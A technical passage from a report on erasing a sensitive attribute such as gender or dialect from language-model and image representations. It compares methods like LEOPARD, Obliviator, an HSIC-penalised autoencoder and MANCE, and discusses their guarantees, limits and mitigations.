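Adapting RUCA or LEACE to the task label changes which averages they equalise, but a nonlinear classifier can still use any other difference between the classes of S. To prevent this, a custodian has to equalise more of the distribution of R across those classes, starting with the covariances, then the averages of many nonlinear functions, and ideally the whole distribution.

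### Equal averages and equal covariances

QLEACE, a 2025 extension of LEACE, equalises the class covariance matrices as well as the class means. As a result, no quadratic function of R can predict S better than a constant guess under a convex loss. This follows from applying the equal-means theorem to a longer vector, which contains the entries of R and the product of every pair of them, including squares. When the classes have equal means and covariances, this vector has the same average in every class. If R is also normally distributed within each class, it is independent of S.

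A single linear map can equalise two different covariance matrices only by discarding dimensions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4 in one class and 4 and 1 in the other. Their sum has variance 5 in both classes, so the custodian can release it. Their difference also has variance 5 in both, but its covariance with the sum is −3 in one class and 3 in the other, so releasing both would again leak information about the class. In general, if one class varies more along m₊ independent directions and the other along the remaining m₋, a projection that equalises the covariances can keep at most min(m₊, m₋) dimensions. This is never more than half of them, and it is zero if one class varies more in every direction.

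A custodian who wants to keep every dimension has to use a separate map for each class. This requires the true S of every record and can create the same kind of leak as Oracle LEACE and orthogonalization. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports an experiment that probably shows this effect. Fresh probes predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 86.8% accuracy from a language model's untreated vectors, and with 99.2% accuracy after the vectors went through a map that matched only the class averages. Shifting every record identically could not have helped the probes, so the shift very likely depended on the label.

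Two classes with equal means and covariances can still differ in their higher-order moments. For example, R could be 1 or −1 with equal probability in the first class, and in the second could be 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but a classifier that checks whether |R| equals 1 always identifies the class correctly.

### Erasure inside one kernel's feature space

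A kernel measures the similarity of two records as the inner product of two longer vectors, whose entries are nonlinear functions of the original records. Kernelised R-LACE and kSAL (the kernel version of SAL) apply linear erasure to these longer vectors. As Akbari and colleagues explain, this stops only classifiers that are linear in those particular vectors. An adversary may still recover the attribute by applying a further nonlinear function to the output.

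The two circles from the start of this report show how badly this can fail. The quadratic kernel (x·x′)² corresponds to three features:

x₁², x₂² and √2 x₁x₂

The classes differ on average in the first two, because their sum is the squared radius, which is 1 on the inner circle and 9 on the outer one. Linear erasure removes that sum and keeps

(x₁² − x₂²)/√2 and √2 x₁x₂

These two numbers again form two concentric circles. The outer circle is now nine times as wide as the inner one, up from three times. The erasure makes the class averages equal in the chosen feature space, but an RBF SVM can separate the classes more easily than before.

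To keep nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute, nonlinear functions of the released vector must have equal averages across the classes, and a richer kernel does not ensure this by itself. Kernel erasure equalises the averages of functions of X and then releases those functions, which a classifier can then process further. Akbari and colleagues note that the method would achieve independence if the transformed vectors were approximately normal, but it does not make them so.

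### A linear projection with a different objective

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measures the released vectors themselves. It is still a linear projection, and it chooses which directions to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the classes. For two classes, and a Gaussian kernel k that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance,

MMD² = E[k(R₀, R₀′)] + E[k(R₁, R₁′)] − 2E[k(R₀, R₁)]

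where R₀ and R₀′ are independent draws from the first class, and R₁ and R₁′ from the second. The first two terms are the average similarity within each class, and the last is twice the similarity between classes. With this kernel, the result is zero only if both classes have the same distribution.

For the earlier example with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 3, a kernel of width 1 gives an MMD² of 0.20. For standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, it gives only 0.007. Such weak differences are therefore easy to miss in a small sample, even though they can add up over many dimensions. A wide kernel hides fine differences, while a narrow one gives almost all pairs of records a similarity near zero. LEOPARD sums five kernels, with widths from an eighth of the typical distance between records to twice that distance.

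The custodian chooses how many dimensions to keep. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, with a penalty that keeps them close to perpendicular and close to length one. A final step replaces the result with the nearest exact projection. A "cascaded" version first removes the differences between the class averages, as LEACE does, and then runs LEOPARD on what remains.

The table shows results on BERT vectors of biographies, where the secret is gender and the task is to predict which of 28 professions the person has. Small neural networks predicted both. FaRM and KRaM are nonlinear erasers that train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each class of S until the classes are hard to tell apart.

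| Release | Dimensions | Gender (chance 53.5%) | Profession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD | 250 | 88.2% | 77.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% |

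A linear projection can thus hide much more from a nonlinear classifier than LEACE does, if it discards enough well-chosen dimensions. The choice of dimensions matters as much as their number, since the two versions of LEOPARD, with 250 dimensions each, differ by 28.5 points in gender accuracy. Minimising the MMD alone apparently left much of the difference between the averages in place, which is why removing that difference first helps so much.

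Cascaded LEOPARD also lowers profession accuracy much more than LEACE does. At 150 dimensions it lost 14.5 points, and further reduction mostly harmed profession prediction. Its profession accuracy was still about 10 points higher than FaRM's and 14 points higher than KRaM's, and its gender accuracy was slightly lower.

The results were different for tweets, where the sensitive attribute was dialect (a proxy for race) and the task was predicting sentiment. FaRM and KRaM both reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7%, where chance is 50%, and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Cascaded LEOPARD had to cut 300 dimensions to 15 to reach 57.2% on dialect, and sentiment accuracy fell to 70.2%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* attributes LEOPARD's weaker results to the limits of linear maps when a network encodes the attribute nonlinearly. A projection can remove a direction in which the classes differ but can't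 bend the space to make them overlap.

All these accuracies probably understate the leakage. The probes were standard scikit-learn networks trained for at most 20 passes over the data, and the experiments did not include an RBF SVM.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

The next group of methods replaces the projection with a neural network, called an encoder, trained to make its output independent of S. These methods measure dependence with HSIC. Given n records, the standard estimator is

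HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH)

K is an n-by-n matrix of similarities between the released vectors, L contains the similarities between the same records' values of S, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the row and column averages. The estimate is large when records that are similar in R also tend to be similar in S.

When S is binary, HSIC equals MMD² times a constant that depends only on the class sizes and the kernel for S. The constant is 1/8 for equally sized classes and one-hot labels. LEOPARD and the encoders therefore minimise the same measure of dependence for binary attributes, but they differ in what kind of map they allow and how they preserve useful information.

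An encoder can reduce HSIC without hiding anything by shrinking its output. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, multiplying R by 0.1 lowers the MMD² from 0.20 to 0.004 at the same kernel width, but an adversary can undo this by multiplying by 10. Both encoder methods below therefore rescale their vectors before computing HSIC. A custodian who reads a very low HSIC in a paper or a log should check that the vectors were rescaled first.

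The matrices K and L also become very large, with about 270 million entries each for a batch of 16,384 records. Both methods approximate the kernel with random Fourier features, which are cosines of random weighted sums of the vector's entries, and measure how these features covary with S. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compared this approximation with the exact calculation at the same batch sizes and found differences of at most 1.9 points, with neither consistently better.

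### Obliviator's two alternating steps

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small encoders. Each encoder takes the previous stage's output Xⁱ and minimises

HSIC(R, S) − τ₁ HSIC(R, X) − τ₂ HSIC(R, Xⁱ) − τ₃ HSIC(R, Y)

where the weights τ control how strongly it preserves the original vectors, the current ones and the task label. The "supervised" version uses all the terms. The "unsupervised" version omits the last, and so does not need Y.

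The second step finds nonlinear functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with X, Xⁱ and Y but have zero covariance with S. This is an eigenvalue problem similar to those behind the compressive-privacy projections, but in a kernel's feature space. The values of the best functions become the next encoder's input. On its own, this step would have the same weakness as kernel erasure. The next encoder addresses this by applying a new kernel to the result and reducing any dependence it finds.

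Akbari and colleagues also tried a single encoder, with one or four hidden layers, instead of the repeated steps. Gender-prediction accuracy on the biographies fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated above chance. Repeated small changes seem easier to train than one large change.

Obliviator was compared with INLP, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM and an adversarially trained network on the biographies and on two collections of tweets. After the best of these earlier methods was applied, classifiers could still predict the attribute 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the data and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned for the task. After Obliviator, their predictions were close to chance in every case. The classifiers included RBF SVMs with several settings, which may explain why the earlier methods leaked more here than in the LEOPARD tests, where KRaM was within three points of chance on the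 biographies.

Most of the running time went into lowering gender-prediction accuracy from about 60% to chance. On unmodified BERT vectors, the unsupervised version took about 160 seconds to lower accuracy from 99.4% to 60%, and another 324 seconds to reach chance. With fine-tuned vectors, going from 63% to chance took 97% of the running time. A custodian who can accept a few points of leakage saves time and probably also preserves more task performance.

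Akbari and colleagues also varied how strongly the task and the secret were associated. In the most skewed version of the tweets, 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and after erasure had lowered a probe's accuracy on dialect to 55%.

| Share of each sentiment class in its commoner dialect | Sentiment, original | Sentiment after erasure |
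| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to a skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. A more direct reason is that the dialect can be inferred from the sentiment. In the last row's sample, guessing the dialect from sentiment alone is right 80% of the time, so hiding the dialect also means hiding much of the sentiment. When dialect and sentiment are unrelated, the loss from nonlinear erasure is less than one point.

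### An autoencoder that receives the attribute separately

Obliviator preserves information by keeping HSIC(R, X) high. HSIC is a poor measure of how much information the release R contains, because scaling R down changes HSIC(R, X) without changing what anyone could learn from R. The October 2026 method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* instead tests whether a second network can reconstruct X.

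The encoder turns X into R, here a list of 512 numbers. The second network, the decoder, receives R together with the true value of S and tries to reproduce X. Training minimises

mean squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(R, S)

Because the decoder gets S separately, the encoder can drop S from R without making the reconstruction worse. The method does not use Y, so the custodian does not need to know what recipients will predict.

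The accompanying theorem covers an ideal case in which S and some other content U determine X, different combinations of S and U always give different vectors, and U is independent of S. If the decoder also reconstructs X perfectly and R is independent of S, then R retains as much information about X as any deterministic release independent of S can.

The proof uses entropy H, the average number of bits needed to specify a quantity, and mutual information I, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For any R that is a function of X and independent of S,

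I(X; R) = I(X; R | S) = H(X | S) − H(X | R, S)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has both R and S. It cannot be negative, so no such release reveals more than H(X | S) bits. Perfect reconstruction makes the term zero and reaches that maximum. Under the assumptions about U, the maximum equals H(U), so perfect reconstruction preserves everything except S.

The theorem shows that a custodian who achieved both independence from S and perfect reconstruction would lose nothing besides S. Because it assumes independence, it does not show that training hides S.

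The autoencoder preserved more task accuracy than Obliviator did. The table compares their accuracy at predicting profession from the biographies when accuracy at predicting gender is roughly the same. The ranges for Obliviator cover its unsupervised and supervised versions.

| Vectors from | Gender accuracy | Autoencoder | Obliviator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
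| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder beat even the version of Obliviator trained on the profession labels. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a custodian who trains once may get a worse result. For LLaMA, gender could still be predicted about nine points more accurately than by always guessing the most common class, so the erasure in the last row is not nearly perfect.

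λ works as RUCA's privacy weight does. Weights of 0.1 to 0.5 kept 76–77% profession accuracy on BERT vectors. At a weight of 5, gender accuracy was 54.7%, about one point above chance, and profession accuracy was 72.3%. Larger weights brought little further protection.

### Following a classifier in small steps

MANCE, published by Avitan and colleagues in July 2026, edits each vector repeatedly instead of training an encoder. It trains a neural network to predict S and finds the direction in which a small change to the vector would most affect the prediction. It restricts the change to directions in which similar, untreated vectors vary, and limits each step to a tenth of the average distance to those vectors. After every eight steps it trains a new network, because removing the clearest signal may expose another.

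The idea behind the restriction is that a network's natural vectors fill only a small part of the space, and moving a vector outside that part damages information unrelated to S. Avitan and colleagues tested this by removing the restriction while keeping the average step strength the same. Without it, the attacker stayed 6 to 10 points above chance on average.

MANCE++, the strongest version, starts from vectors already treated with LEACE and the two-direction removal described earlier, which had not been enough for gender or safety. The table compares MANCE++ with Obliviator on 39 combinations of language model and attribute. Each row limits how much accuracy the edit may lose on a second label that it should preserve, such as profession when the secret is gender. "At chance" means that accuracy on the secret attribute is within half a point of the constant guess, counted only among cases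 where the method stayed within the limit.

| Loss allowed on the second label | MANCE++: points above chance | At chance | Obliviator: points above chance | At chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 4.3 | 13 of 39 |
| 3 points | 0.0 | 32 of 37 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| 5 points | 0.0 | 34 of 38 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| 10 points | 0.0 | 35 of 39 | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |

The difference is largest for gender. When a loss of up to five points on profession was allowed, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance for 12 of the 13 language models, and Obliviator did so for none. However, the paper's results for Obliviator are inconsistent, as another table lists its leakage as zero and counts only 13 to 19 cases within the limits, instead of 39.

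I would not take the zeros for MANCE++ as evidence of independence. In each case, Avitan and colleagues chose the editing step at which the attacker's accuracy on the *test* records was closest to chance. With up to 60 steps to choose from, some will look better than they are. In addition, the attacker was a small neural network trained on 7,200 records, of the same general kind as the networks that guided the edits. An RBF SVM or a nearest-neighbour classifier might do better. They describe these results as measurements under one probing procedure rather than guarantees.

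The image experiments used even less data, with 1,200 CelebA photographs per attribute for training and 300 for testing. With 300 test photographs, each accuracy has a standard error of almost three points for an evenly split attribute. LEACE appeared to leave only a few points of leakage in this test, but in He and colleagues' much larger CelebA experiment, a neural network could still predict the attributes well after LEACE. A strong result for MANCE++ on 1,200 photographs is therefore weak evidence that the method would withstand an adversary with many more.

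No published comparison includes both MANCE and the autoencoder. Both can produce vectors of the original size, which a custodian can put back into the network that produced the originals. MANCE does this directly, while the autoencoder needs its decoder. Decoding each record with its own value of S would put S back into the vectors. If the custodian uses the same value for every record instead, the decoded vectors cannot reveal more about S than R does, because anyone with R and the decoder could compute them.

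### What the guarantees cover

If the kernels are characteristic, zero HSIC in the whole population means that the representation and the sensitive attribute are independent, so no classifier can predict the attribute from the representation better than chance. Training an encoder, however, only reduces an estimate of HSIC from a sample, and a small estimate does not limit how accurate the best classifier can be.

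Suppose R is a number between 0 and 1 with three decimal places, and S is 0 when the last digit is even and 1 when it is odd. The last digit then determines S exactly. But a Gaussian kernel of width 1 barely distinguishes neighbouring thousandths, and the MMD² between the classes is about one millionth. A value that small cannot be reliably distinguished from zero with a batch of 16,384 records, so an encoder that produced this R would appear to have hidden S.

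Trained encoders can do something similar by mixing the classes in a fine pattern instead of making them overlap. This may explain why an RBF SVM with a narrow kernel succeeded where neural networks failed in Akbari and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. The researchers use that SVM in their audits partly to detect such patterns. Rounding R or adding a little noise would remove very fine patterns.

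The results of the autoencoder's independence test are more encouraging. On tweets that the encoder had not seen, HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67 in one collection and 84 in the other, so the dependence that the test still detected in large samples was weak. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* states that its finite training procedure may not meet the theorem's conditions. It bounds how much of U an imperfect reconstruction can lose, but not how much of S remains.

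The assumption that U is independent of S is also unrealistic for many releases. Professions differ in their shares of men and women, and a diagnosis can predict a treatment. In a simulation, the researchers gradually made one of three components of U depend on S. The encoder kept the accuracy of predicting S at chance throughout and preserved the two unrelated components, but it lost more of the third as its dependence on S grew. In the prompts labelled as toxic or not, topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an eraser that lowers this accuracy to 50% must also remove information about the topic. Toxicity could still be predicted from the autoencoder's converted vectors with 77.1% accuracy.

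A deterministic release R may have to lose a lot of information to hide S perfectly, even when it doesn't have to serve a particular task. Suppose the first class of S contains two equally common vectors and the second contains three equally common vectors, all different. R is independent of S only if each of its values has the same probability in both classes. These probabilities are multiples of ½ in the first class and multiples of ⅓ in the second, so they can match only if they are all 0 or 1. Any deterministic R that hides S perfectly is therefore constant, which makes it useless.

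Randomness solves the problem in this example. Let R be a pair with one vector from each class, the record's own and one drawn at random from the other class. Each of the six possible pairs is then equally common in both classes, so R is independent of S. Anyone who also knows S can read X from the pair, so R reaches the bound of H(X | S), which is 1.29 bits if the classes are equally common. However, to build such a release, the custodian has to know how common every vector is in each class. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) proves limits on perfect erasure and examines when an eraser can reach the bound.

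These theorems are compatible with the conjecture in *LEACE* that protecting vectors from general nonlinear adversaries is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. The autoencoder's theorem describes an ideal release, while the conjecture is about how hard it is to find one and to know that you have found it. The theorem also assumes some knowledge of how the data arose, namely that they consist of S and an independent remainder. Results on biographies and tweets show that these methods can remove most of what current probes find in data of that kind, but the experiments do not cover data in which S takes an unusual form. Even an R that is independent of S may reveal S to someone who also knows Y.

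### What to do when a probe still succeeds

**Releasing fewer dimensions** is the simplest option for a custodian who knows the task. RUCA outputs only a few numbers, and LEOPARD can project to a low rank, so any classifier has less to combine. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* suggests setting a maximum probe accuracy and keeping as many dimensions as that limit allows. Obliviator can also produce very small outputs. At one stage, it had reduced fine-tuned BERT vectors to three numbers, from which classifiers predicted profession with about 85% accuracy and gender with about 60%.

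Keeping only a few dimensions does not by itself guarantee that S is hidden, because a single number can encode S exactly. So the custodian still has to run the probes, and should round the numbers. Recipients also can no longer use the release for other tasks.

The custodian can release only a single yes-or-no prediction of Y as R. Because R then has only two possible values, a table of predictions against S shows everything R reveals about S, whichever classifier the adversary uses. If the prediction is positive for 65% of people with the attribute and 15% of people without it, the best possible AUROC is ½ + (0.65 − 0.15)/2 = 0.75. Splitting the table by true diagnosis shows the conditional leakage.

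This does not stop imputation, and a biased classifier can reveal more about S than the true label would. In this example, an adversary using the true labels, with rates of 60% and 20%, could reach an AUROC of only 0.70. Releasing a probability instead of a yes or no gives the adversary more information, and so do more labels, as the four-cluster example showed. Many predictions about the same person also reveal more together. Twenty yes-or-no predictions have over a million possible combinations, so the custodian must again test a vector with classifiers. Recipients also cannot use predictions to train a model for a new task.

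**Adding random noise** weakens every attack, including unknown ones, because an adversary who does not know the noise cannot subtract it. It also blurs fine patterns such as the odd and even digits, but it usually lowers performance on the permitted task too. In the worked example for RUCA, suppose the numbers are normally distributed within each class with equal variances. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to DCA's number lowers the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.62 for S and from 0.79 to 0.70 for Y. RUCA at p = 16 hides S better, with an AUROC of 0.54, and preserves Y better, with an AUROC of 0.76.

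Enough noise gives a guarantee that no projection can match. A local form of differential privacy requires that no output be more than e^ε times as likely for one person's record as for another's. If S is evenly split, no classifier can then predict it with accuracy above

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 62% for ε = 0.5. The bound needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but it applies to every evenly split yes-or-no label, so nobody could predict such a Y with more than 62% accuracy either. For one number between −1 and 1, the standard way to achieve ε = 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.7, almost three times the number's whole range. An average over 10,000 people would still be fairly precise, but a diagnosis for one patient would not. Repeated releases about the same person with fresh noise weaken the guarantee, because an adversary can average them.

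The custodian can restrict access by keeping R on its own computers, letting approved researchers train models there, and checking what they take away. This protects against people without access and makes it harder for those with access to attach their own values of S to the records. Contracts can forbid such attempts, and logs can help detect them. The custodian can also end access when a better attack appears, which is impossible after sending out copies.

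Access controls do not remove information about S from R. An approved researcher who breaks the rules, or an intruder who copies the files, can still mount the same attacks, and a model trained on R may reveal something about S once it leaves the custodian's computers. Erasing S from the vectors or compressing them before granting access limits the damage in those cases, so the two measures work well together.
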